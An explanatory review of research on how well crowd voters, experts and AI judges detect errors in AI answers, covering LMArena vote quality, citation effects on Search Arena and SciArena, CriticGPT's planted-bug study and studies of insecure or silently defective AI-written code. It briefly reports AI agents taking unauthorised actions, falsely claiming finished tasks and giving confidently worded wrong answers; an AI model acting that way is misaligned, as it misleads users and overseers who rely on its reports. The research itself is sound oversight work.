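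Surge AI reached a much harsher conclusion. In a post that Plushcap, an index of company blogs, lists as "LMArena is a cancer on AI" and dates to December 2025, it reported re-judging 500 of the site's votes and disagreeing with 52% of them. In one of its two examples, voters preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so voters could have caught the mistake with simple arithmetic.

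Surge has a commercial interest here because it sells the work of careful paid raters. Plushcap also lists an earlier Surge post on how Anthropic uses the company to train and evaluate Claude. LMArena has its own interests, since investors put $100 million into it at a $600 million valuation, according to Surge.

The bigger problem is that Surge published almost nothing about its method. The post doesn't identify the judges or their qualifications, or explain how Surge selected the 500 votes. It also doesn't report whether the judges knew how the public had voted, how often they agreed with each other, or whether they could choose a tie or reject both answers. These details affect how to interpret the 52% disagreement rate. If the judges had to pick a winner, that rate would make the votes no better than coin flips. If they could also choose a tie or "both are bad", some disagreements would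 be cases where a voter picked the better of two weak answers and a stricter judge rejected both.

Disagreement is not the same as error, although Surge headed this part of the post "52% Wrong". Even the trained economists in the study by Xu and colleagues often disagreed. Disagreement is also more common when the answers are close in quality, and Chatbot Arena tends to pair models of similar strength.

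The two checks therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Chiang and colleagues tested unequal models from 2023 and found that the public usually picked the right winner. Surge published its check nearly two years later and objected to many of the votes, including at least two for a false answer. Neither reported how often a wrong answer beat a correct one, which is the number needed to settle the question.

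### Voters who have become harder to please

Voters can say that both answers are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines how voters used that option in 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The study kept only battles between models that had not changed, such as dated versions that the developer had promised not to change.

Voters rejected both answers 17.1% of the time on average, and the share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. In fourteen pairs that met often in both years, it went from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. (The researchers followed voters by an identifier derived from their network address, which several people can share.)

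Yet the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat in 2024. Voters had raised their standards without changing their minds about which model was better. They may have been noticing more errors or got used to better answers. The researchers couldn't check which, because the voting records didn't include the text of the prompts and answers.

### Votes by education and profession

SEAL Showdown, a rival to Chatbot Arena, offers some evidence on whether better-educated people vote differently. Scale AI, another company that sells rated data, runs the site and asks users of its chat application to compare two answers in the middle of a conversation. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), 89% of the users had at least attended college. Scale classed 57% as having an advanced or professional degree, although its "professional" group includes people with a bachelor's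 degree and a job in a professional field.

These users preferred longer answers too. An answer 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. They also favoured richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale suspects that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

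A degree evidently doesn't remove the preference for long answers, but the report doesn't compare voters by education, so it can't show whether a degree weakens that preference. Most prompts needed no more than a school or undergraduate education, and many were casual chat, for which a pleasant, detailed answer may well be better.

*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) splits Showdown's votes by occupation, using users' résumés. Across 108,176 battles, people in different professions preferred different models, even after the researchers controlled for style and prompt topic. In 32,535 battles about coding, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models higher than other users did.

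Engineers can judge code better than most people, so their preference is some evidence that the Claude models wrote better code than the general vote suggested. But engineers also ask more about managing large systems, while other users ask more about AI models and spreadsheets, so the two groups may have disagreed partly because they saw different answers. The researchers had no gold labels and did not compare how much each group favoured length.

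Arena introduced an "Expert" leaderboard in November 2025, but the name is misleading. According to the changelog, the site selects the prompts with the deepest reasoning and most specific wording, about 5.5% of the total. The changelog doesn't mention checking anyone's credentials, although Arena's help page refers to "expert contributors".

Even with style control, the choice of prompts makes a large difference. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares style-controlled scores from December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were nearly tied on general prompts, with 1460 and 1465 points. On expert prompts, Claude had 1545 and Grok had 1440, so Claude would win about 65% of their battles. Hard questions may reveal weaknesses that easy ones hide, or the people who ask them may be better at spotting a bad answer. The leaderboard can't separate these explanations because the same person writes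 the prompt and casts the vote.

### How the site works in 2026

Since September 2025, Arena has filtered its votes more strictly, removing those from people whose choices look statistically arbitrary. In March 2026, it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias, as it had for length.

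Chatbot Arena's operators have not applied style control to every ranking. In August 2025, they left it out of the ranking of models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently and they wanted to study the effect first.

In June 2026, the site launched Agent Arena, which ranks models that carry out tasks with tools. As well as preference votes, it records what happens during the work, such as whether users download the files, express disapproval or have to correct the model. An Alignment Index followed in October, covering failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. A language model now makes some of these judgements, including whether a command the agent ran failed.

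## Citations as a sign of quality: the general public and researchers compared

Citations let a rater check an answer against its sources, as WebGPT's paid raters did. But the number of citations is a surface feature, and an answer can include many links that have little to do with its claims.

Two platforms modelled on Chatbot Arena offer some evidence of what voters respond to. Search Arena collected votes from the public on answers with web sources, and SciArena collected votes from researchers on answers that cite scientific papers.

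### What the public rewarded

Search Arena opened in March 2025 as a separate tab on Chatbot Arena. In seven weeks, 11,650 people from 136 countries used it and cast 12,652 votes. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the prompts and found that only 19% asked for a single fact. The rest mostly asked for things like analysis, recommendations or practical guidance.

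The researchers added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula, as LMSYS had done for style control. Length had a weight of 0.334 and the number of citations 0.209. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is one unit ahead in citations has a 55% chance of winning. The researchers normalised the differences, so a unit is probably a typical gap between two answers, not a single citation.

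The kind of source also mattered a little. Voters tended to favour answers citing technology sites such as Stack Overflow (0.073), community platforms such as Substack (0.061) and social media (0.057), and to disfavour those citing Wikipedia (−0.071). Judging from the rejected answers, voters may have had sensible reasons for disfavouring Wikipedia. Its articles are often long and broad, and they can be out of date for questions about very recent events, such as last night's match.

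### How a language model classed each citation

Miroyan and colleagues examined about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each type of request, to find out whether voters cared if the citations were any good. They downloaded the cited web pages and used a language model to split each answer into separate claims. The model then classified the page cited for each claim as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it.

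Suppose an answer gives 1998 as the year a museum opened and cites the museum's website. The citation is supporting if the page also gives 1998, irrelevant if the page lists only ticket prices, and contradicting if the page gives 1989.

The researchers counted the pairs of each kind in every answer and added the three counts to the formula. Supporting pairs had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant pairs 0.27. When two models are equally strong, one more unit of either gives an answer a 57% chance of winning. Contradicting pairs had no significant effect.

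In the irrelevant citations that the researchers inspected, the model had invented a connection, cited a loosely related page or inferred something slightly different from what the source said. Voters can notice these problems only if they open the link and read the page quite closely.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users may be influenced by the mere presence of citations, but stress that their analysis is correlational. Answers with many cited claims, relevant or not, are usually longer and make more claims overall. Voters who ignored the citations and liked thorough answers could produce positive weights for both relevant and irrelevant citations. Sorting mistakes by the language model would also push the two weights closer together. The result is good evidence that voters didn't punish irrelevant citations, but weaker evidence that the citations themselves won votes.

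The votes weren't random. On a sample of 100, three expert annotators agreed with the voters 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers did not expect full agreement, since only the person who wrote a prompt knows exactly what they wanted.

### What the researchers rewarded

SciArena (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) began with 102 researchers, all graduate students with at least two peer-reviewed publications and some experience of using AI tools to search the literature. Of these, 42 were in engineering, 28 in the natural sciences, 16 in healthcare and 16 in the humanities and social sciences. Each attended an hour of training before voting.

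The site is now open to anyone. It excludes votes from people whose choices look anomalous, but this check doesn't consider credentials. By January 2026 it had 20,832 votes. Zhao and colleagues give that number for both the initial phase and the whole dataset, so it is unclear how many votes came from outside the original group.

When a researcher asks a question, the site searches a large collection of papers and picks the 30 most relevant passages. It gives the same passages to two models, and each writes an answer with citations. Another model then removes any formatting and puts the citations into one style.

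The researchers' votes were fairly consistent. When a second researcher from a similar background judged 400 of the same pairs, the two agreed 82% of the time. Researchers who judged a pair again at least two weeks later gave the same verdict 94% of the time. Three of the paper's authors also reviewed 150 votes from the wider community. They didn't know the subject well enough to judge 17 of them, and considered 9% of the rest wrong.

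Zhao and colleagues repeated the citation analysis on 3,000 votes, using OpenAI's o4-mini to compare each cited passage with the answer. They combined irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category.

| Feature of the answer | Weight on Search Arena | Weight on SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (irrelevant and contradicting together) |
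| Contradicting citations | not significant | counted with irrelevant ones |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

On SciArena, one more unit of supporting citations gives an answer a 54% chance of beating an equally strong model's answer, and one more unit of bad citations gives it a 46% chance. Researchers on SciArena also gave length less weight than the public did on Chatbot Arena (0.25), Search Arena (0.33) or Vision Arena (0.27), where people compare answers about images. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that SciArena has less length bias and more reliable votes.

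However, raters can prefer well-cited answers without catching mistakes. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes involving OpenAI's o3, the top-ranked model, and credited it with more detail about the cited papers, more professional terminology, clearer structure and broader coverage. In one example, o3 and Claude Opus 4 cited the same paper about how many meanings children's words have on average. Claude's answer said growth slows at about 31 months, while o3's said near 32. Both numbers may be rounded from the same figure, but Zhao and colleagues praise o3's extra detail without mentioning the difference.

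Neither platform has gold labels, so neither can show how often voters accepted a wrong answer.

### Whether expertise explains the difference

The two groups of voters saw different answers, and several differences between the platforms could change the weights even if the voters were identical.

On Search Arena, each model did its own searching, and models that retrieved more pages tended to cite more. One version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro retrieved more web content than another and won 63.9% of its battles, while the other won 57.6%. Some of the public's apparent preference for citations may therefore have been a preference for better-researched answers. On SciArena, both models work from the same 30 passages, so an extra citation doesn't mean that a model searched more widely.

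Search Arena's public voters gave less weight to length when they asked for a single fact. The weight fell from 0.334 to 0.156, close to SciArena's 0.141, although SciArena's questions are mostly about concepts, recent progress and open problems. The drop shows that the weight is not a fixed trait of the voters and can change with what they want from an answer.

Formatting probably explains less. Long answers may look better organised with headings and lists, which SciArena removes, but the formula that produced Chatbot Arena's 0.25 already adjusts for headers, lists and bold text. The scale of the measurements could matter more. If the researchers divided length by its typical spread, the weight would be smaller on a site where answers differ less in length, even if voters liked extra words just as much.

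Researchers could also ask about their own field. Someone who has already read a cited paper can notice, without opening it, that it doesn't support the claim. This advantage is narrow, because they might not have it on a question from another discipline. The hour of training may also have helped by making the original voters look at citations more carefully.

These differences don't easily explain the change of sign. Shared passages or plainer text might shrink the weight on irrelevant citations towards zero, but they give voters no obvious reason to count such citations against an answer. The negative weight is therefore the best evidence here that researchers judge citations differently from the public. Some doubt remains because the category combines irrelevant citations with ones that contradict the answer. If researchers objected only to the contradicting citations and overlooked irrelevant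 ones as the public did, the combined weight could still be negative. To isolate the effect of expertise, someone would have to show both groups the same answers.

Results from another platform, ScienceArena, suggest that researchers can be impressed by the number of citations too. *OmniScientist*, a 2025 paper on a system of AI research agents, describes the platform, whose developers invited PhD students and faculty members to vote. The paper reports that literature reviews with more citations consistently won, even when they discussed each reference only briefly, and calls this a visual bias. However, it gives no figures, and a literature review is supposed to cover many papers. In the paper's example, the weaker answer had only five citations, which is a fair reason to reject it.

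When the same platform's voters judged AI-written reviews of a single paper, they preferred short ones that focused on the main strengths and weaknesses. The developers illustrate this with a review of 7,256 words, more than four times as long as its rival. Whether these voters preferred longer text seems to have depended on its purpose.

### A second look at SciArena's votes

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (August 2026), Hou, Daumé and colleagues re-analysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons of answers from 23 models. They kept only pairs with a clear winner in which both answers had at least one citation.

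They used a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates overall effects while allowing for differences between groups in the data:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₅x₅ + u))).

As in style control, each x is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each b is that feature's weight. The term u adjusts for the models, question type and subject, so that a strong model's wins aren't credited to its style. The five features are the number of citations, their variety, the age of the sources, the length of the answer and its unique content, meaning how much of it the other answer doesn't cover.

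Variety is the Shannon index,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to one paper give an H of 0, two citations to each of two papers give 1, and one citation to each of four papers gives 2.

Hou and colleagues then converted the weights into percentage points. The table shows how much an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead in one feature grows by one standard deviation. The ResearchQA column comes from a separate set of 169 judgements by PhD-level annotators.

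| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Variety of sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Unique content | +4.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Age of sources | +0.7 (not significant) | not available |
| Mismatched citations | not measured | −10.1 |

Hou and colleagues found no reliable preference for length in the SciArena votes, although Zhao and colleagues had found a positive weight of 0.141. One likely reason is that Hou and colleagues adjusted for unique content. Longer answers usually say more, and researchers seem to have rewarded the additional material rather than length itself. The two analyses also used different selections of votes and different formulas, which could also explain the difference.

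The negative effect of citations makes more sense alongside the positive effect of variety. Suppose two answers draw evenly on the same four papers, but one cites each paper once and the other three times. Both have an H of 2, but the second has twelve citations instead of four. The formula compares answers with equal variety, so a higher count often means repeated references to the same papers. Researchers may have found the repetition distracting. The effect is small, and Hou and colleagues do not claim that adding citations causes an answer to lose.

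### The PhD annotators who preferred longer answers

The 169 judgements come from *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a large set of research questions built from published survey articles. To validate it, the researchers recruited 31 annotators, nearly all of them PhD students, through university email lists and paid them $25 an hour. The annotators worked in eight fields, and about half were in natural language processing. Two annotators agreed 84% of the time on which answer was better, similar to the agreement on SciArena.

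Among these annotators, making an answer one standard deviation longer added 21.4 percentage points to its chance of winning (95% confidence interval 13.9 to 29.0), which would raise a 50% chance to about 71%. Although the sample is small, there is little doubt that longer answers tended to win. On Search Arena, the public's weight of 0.334 would raise a 50% chance only to 58%, assuming its unit is also one standard deviation.

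The annotators may not have been judging by length, though. Every pair compared the same two systems, one built on GPT-4.1 mini and the other on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the formula had no term for which system wrote which answer. If one system usually wrote answers that were both longer and better, the formula would attribute the effect of quality to length. Length and quality are much easier to separate in SciArena, which has 23 models. The ResearchQA systems also selected their own passages from the papers they found, so one may have had better material to write from.

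The annotators' other task may also have affected their preferences. They scored how fully each answer covered a checklist of points, such as whether it explained a certain mechanism or cited a certain paper. Longer answers tend to do better on such checklists. When Yifei and colleagues lifted a 250-word limit, the average answer from Perplexity's deep research system grew from 267 words to 1,431, and its coverage, as scored by a language model, rose from 76% to 85%. Annotators who had just looked for eight points in each answer had good reason to prefer the one that contained more of them.

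Experts do not always ignore length. Two groups made up largely of graduate researchers judged cited answers to scientific questions, and length had no clear effect on one group's judgments but a very large effect on the other's. The experts recruited by Xu and colleagues also usually picked the longer answer. A more defensible claim is that SciArena's researchers didn't reward length beyond the content it added, under conditions that made content easier to compare. Hou and colleagues suspect that differences in the annotators, the set-up and the models explain the conflicting results, and leave the question to future work.

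The two groups agreed more about citations. Both preferred a wider variety of sources and, with variety held equal, fewer citations. The PhD annotators also marked down answers whose inline citations didn't match the reference list, for example a "[7]" in the text with no seventh entry. A careful member of the public could catch this too, since it takes no knowledge of the field.

### AI judges on the same answers

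Hou and colleagues also had four open AI models judge which answer was better. On SciArena's pairs, three of the models favoured longer answers by 9 to 11 points per standard deviation, though people had shown no such preference. The fourth, Skywork-Critic, trained specifically to judge answers, did not favour longer answers. None of the four penalised mismatched citations as strongly as the PhD annotators had.

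The AI judges could not open the sources, so the researchers damaged the reference lists of the ResearchQA answers to see what the judges responded to. Shuffling the words of each title or changing the publication years made all four models 6 to 20 points less likely to choose an answer. Wrong but believable years had a larger effect than future years, which are plainly impossible. Swapping the web links between references, so that titles pointed to the wrong papers, lowered an answer's chances by only 2 to 4 points.

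## Programmers who miss errors in code and answers written by AI

A programmer who doubts some code can run it, which is a more direct check than reading a cited source, so wrong answers should go unnoticed less often in programming than in most subjects. But running code tests it only on the inputs someone thinks to try, and many bugs appear only on other inputs. Code can also work as intended and still have a security flaw that an attacker could exploit.

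### ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions

Programmers answer each other's questions on Stack Overflow, which banned answers written by ChatGPT because wrong ones were common and could easily mislead people. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, put 517 of the site's questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Two of the researchers spent about 216 hours checking each sentence of its answers against the accepted human answers, official documentation and tutorials. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers.

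The most common cause of error was that ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. Of the errors in the code itself, 48% were faulty logic, 39% were the wrong use of a function or library, and only 2% were syntax errors. A syntax error usually stops a program from running, so a programmer finds it at once, but code with faulty logic may run and give a wrong result.

The researchers then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to judge some of these answers. The participants had three to eight years of programming experience. For each question, they saw ChatGPT's answer and a human one in the same format and in random order. ChatGPT's answers to five of the eight questions were wrong. Participants could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes and judged answers to about five questions on average, or about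 two minutes per answer.

All 12 participants tested code from at least one answer, but they still failed to recognise a wrong answer 39.34% of the time. That figure comes from a few dozen judgements, so the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

Participants preferred the human answers 65.18% of the time and rated them 4.41 out of 5 for correctness, against 3.21 for ChatGPT's. They preferred ChatGPT's answers the other 34.82% of the time, and 77.27% of those answers contained misinformation. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so someone who ignored correctness and saw every question equally often would have picked a wrong ChatGPT answer about 63% of the time. The gap between 63% and 77% could be chance in so small a sample, but participants who chose ChatGPT's answers clearly weren't picking out the correct ones.

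In interviews, seven participants said they had believed wrong answers because the explanations seemed logical and insightful, and the solutions were comprehensive and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between participants' self-reported familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors, but with 12 people, the study could have missed a fairly large effect.

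Four participants also preferred ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language, and one said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, Kabir and colleagues counted 13% more words expressing confidence or influence in ChatGPT's answers than in human ones. ChatGPT also used phrases such as "this will certainly fix it". Hosking's crowd workers missed more errors when a model wrote in a confident tone, and the programmers in Kabir's study also missed many errors, even though they could run the code.

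Participants correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, so knowing the source did not stop them from being misled.

### How OpenAI measured the bugs its contractors missed

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied raters who had far longer than two minutes to check an answer. The raters were contractors from the pool that rated answers for training ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. Like the people who judged programs for Wen and colleagues, they could run the code. They could also consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4% of them.

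To measure what raters miss, a researcher has to know where the bugs are. McAleese and colleagues solved this by having contractors plant them:

1. A contractor took a program that ChatGPT had written for a user's request and edited it to add a subtle bug.
2. The contractor described the bug in writing, as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. They ran an AI critic on the program three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
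4. Another contractor, who had not seen the description, reviewed the program and wrote a critique. AI models wrote critiques of the same program.
5. Contractors who didn't know who had written each critique compared it with the description. They rated how clearly it pointed out the planted bug, from 1 (definitely missed) to 7 (definitely included).

The description of the recorded bug serves as a gold label. Without it, a contractor reading a critique has to decide whether its complaints are true and whether it missed something worse, which is as hard as reviewing the program. The contractors agreed with each other much more about whether a critique mentioned the recorded bug than about whether it was complete or contained trivial complaints.

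The researchers tested two AI reviewers. One was ChatGPT, prompted to find faults. The other was CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model they had trained with RLHF to write critiques, mostly of programs with planted bugs. Both caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught the most. The paper shows the three detection rates in a chart but gives no percentages in its text. The researchers estimated by simple extrapolation that OpenAI would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in pre-training to bring ChatGPT up to CriticGPT's level.

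CriticGPT had an advantage because the planted bugs resembled the ones it had trained on. Ordinary ChatGPT didn't have this advantage but still beat the contractors, even though the contractors had picked bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed.

McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why people did worse, and give three reasons, in order of importance. Contractors made fewer comments without AI help, even though they spent 50 minutes on a program. Some lacked specific knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. Some of the planted bugs were also hard to spot.

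The first reason is partly about effort, since reviews that make more points are more likely to catch a bug. Extra time may not help much if a reviewer stops looking after finding one or two problems. The second fits the results for experts elsewhere, who needed to know the exact topic and not just the general field. The researchers add that better reviewers surely exist, but these contractors were typical of the experienced people who supplied OpenAI's training data.

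### Planted bugs and the ones models make

A planted bug may not look like a bug that a model would produce. In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) sorted 333 bugs from three early code models into ten types, one of which is adding something nobody asked for. In their example, Codex, an early OpenAI model, was asked for a function that returns a program's command-line flags as a single string with spaces between them. It wrote a short, tidy function that collected the flags correctly and then sorted them in the last line. The request hadn't mentioned sorting, and the sorting made the function fail its tests. Tambon and colleagues think a human developer would rarely do this, so a contractor asked to plant a bug probably wouldn't think of it.

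McAleese and colleagues therefore also used naturally occurring bugs. These came from programs that a rater had scored low during ordinary work and where the rater had pointed out a clear fault.

| | Planted bugs | Bugs that raters had already found |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the bug | A contractor editing ChatGPT's code | ChatGPT |
| Severity | Higher on average | Lower on average |
| Difficulty for people | Harder to spot | Easier to spot |
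| How often raters preferred an AI critique to a contractor's | More than 80% | 63% (CriticGPT) |

The second set is easier for people because a person had already caught every bug in it. Contractors' critiques were also more complete on this set, and the AI's lead over them was smaller. Detection rates therefore probably understate how well people catch typical mistakes when measured on planted bugs, and overstate it when measured on already-detected bugs. Neither set includes the bugs that ChatGPT made and nobody noticed, which are the ones that would mislead training.

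The preference figures are weaker evidence than the detection results. The contractors who compared critiques may have been swayed by style, as other raters can be, and they often disagreed about which critique was better overall.

### Errors in answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues looked for errors that raters had missed. They had CriticGPT critique a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that one rater had judged "flawless". Most of these answers had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. The researchers say this turned up hundreds of errors.

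For comparison, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, and only 6% received similarly poor ratings. A second review by a similar person therefore found few of the mistakes that the first had missed.

The two figures describe different groups of answers. The 24% applies only to answers the critic had flagged, so it doesn't mean a quarter of the "flawless" data was bad. Contractors who read a confident critique may also have accepted some false complaints, and the researchers had no gold labels for these answers. Even so, a rater's top mark was clearly weak evidence that an answer had no serious fault.

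### Reviewers who are shown an AI's critique

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than the contractors did. A critic that catches more real bugs tends to report more false ones too, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both.

The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining the model. CriticGPT generated 28 candidate critiques for each program, and a reward model scored them. The system then picked the critique with the highest value of

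reward score + m × number of passages criticised,

where m sets how much to favour longer critiques. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one critique complains about two passages and scores 1.0, and another complains about six and scores 0.6. If m is 0.05, the short critique wins by 1.1 to 0.9. If m is 0.2, the long one wins by 1.8 to 1.4. A higher m catches more bugs and adds more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best training data, since finding out would mean collecting a whole set of ratings at each setting and training a model on it.

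Contractors working with CriticGPT did better on this trade-off than CriticGPT alone. They received its critique as a draft they could edit, and they often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own. Their reviews were much more complete than those they wrote alone and about as complete as CriticGPT's. The joint reviews contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's, but more invented and trivial problems than reviews by people without AI help. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the joint reviews to purely human ones 60% of the time, slightly less often than they preferred CriticGPT's own.

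In one test, an early version of the critic made no significant difference to contractors' accuracy. The researchers took difficult competition problems whose solutions they could check automatically, and showed contractors one solution that passed and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct one and couldn't run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, while the critic got one attempt to explain what was wrong.

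Later experiments with AI reviews also had mixed results. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. The reviews drew their attention to particular parts of the code, so they may have paid less attention to the rest. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well five models could judge whether a program met its written requirements. The models often rejected correct programs, especially when given more elaborate instructions, and some also accepted a noticeable share of buggy ones. A rater who trusts such a reviewer would accept fewer buggy programs but reject many correct ones.

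### Insecure code and the people who trusted it

Security flaws are especially easy to miss because insecure code often does everything the user asked for. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues had participants complete security-related programming tasks, and only some participants had an AI assistant. Those with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure, according to the summary in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026).

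One of the tasks asked for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". McAleese and colleagues later gave it to GPT-4, whose function checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". The check accepts every file in the folder and blocks a file in "/home", but it also accepts a file in a neighbouring folder called "/safedir-private", because that path begins with the same characters. A user who tries one permitted file and one forbidden one will probably see the right result both times. CriticGPT spotted the flaw, although it also overstated less serious problems.

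Participants in Perry's study had a harder job than ordinary raters in one way, because they were judging work that was partly their own. The finding also applies to the assistants of 2022. Newer models write better code, but code that works can still be insecure. In BaxBench, a test in which models write whole server programs, roughly half of the programs that worked correctly were still open to attack, according to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*.

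People's confidence also seems to depend little on how secure their code is. In a user study, *HiLDe* (2025) compared an ordinary coding assistant with one that let people see and choose alternatives as the model wrote. People using the second assistant wrote more secure code, but both groups were almost equally sure that their solutions were correct (4.4 with the second assistant and 4.5 with the ordinary one).

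### Short statements that programmers could not judge

Because reading a whole program is slow, some researchers have proposed that people review something shorter, such as assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result and stops the program with an error if the statement is false. A programmer who knows that an assertion is right can use it to test code without reading all of it.

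Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether programmers can tell right assertions from wrong ones. They recruited 86 people who could read Python, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each person saw ten short functions, each with an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and said whether the assertion correctly described what the function does. The researchers told them to assume the function itself was correct.

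Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the wrong ones. Half of the assertions were wrong, so about 41% of those they accepted were wrong. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The wrong assertion looked plausible but failed to remove repeats. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two and raises an error. Only 10% of those who saw this assertion realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. Participants were not simply agreeing with everything, because for another function, which dealt with matching brackets, 82% rejected the wrong assertion but only 18% accepted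 the correct one.

In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud as they judged five assertions each. They did best when they could compare the assertion with the function's description clause by clause and notice that a condition was missing. This comparison doesn't reveal errors in how the conditions work together. When they decided that an assertion was wrong, they usually confirmed this by thinking of an input on which it would fail. They made most of their mistakes when they relied partly on intuition, and seven of the 12 responses that involved intuition were wrong.

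In the main experiment, participants who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. Those who rejected it may have spent part of the extra time looking for a counterexample after they had already become suspicious.

Participants judged assertions with a plain-English comment no more accurately than assertions without one, even when the comment was exactly right. When the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% with no comment, and confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant only in comparison with exact comments. Li, Treude and Turel (2025) tested 173 programmers in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* and found that comments written by an AI affected how much of its code people adopted, regardless of their expertise.

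In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, participants' years of programming, skill in Python and practice with assertions did not predict their accuracy. Most participants already had a fair amount of experience, so the study can't show how beginners would compare. Its assertions also come from models that are several generations old.

### Defects that passed the automatic checks

By 2026, many programmers were giving whole tasks to AI agents that edit files, run tests and report that they have finished. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of work in a laboratory. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it was wrong and failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it was wrong but passed the check. The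 researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants corrected 28 of the 71 silent defects and handed in the other 43 (61%) as finished work. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect.

Most of them had tried to check the code. In the billing task, for example, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task would not necessarily expose this. Trying a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 cases:

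| Step | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 (and 2 more by other routes) |

The largest drop-off was between doing any check and doing one relevant to the defect. General checks were typically rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to review its own code. In five cases, participants had proof of the defect on the screen but did not understand what it meant.

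Skill made a difference here, but frequent use of AI agents did not. Beginners in Python corrected 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the programmers rated their own skill. But unlike the participants in Kaufman's study, they had to devise their own tests and repair the code, and experience may help more with that than with judging a single line.

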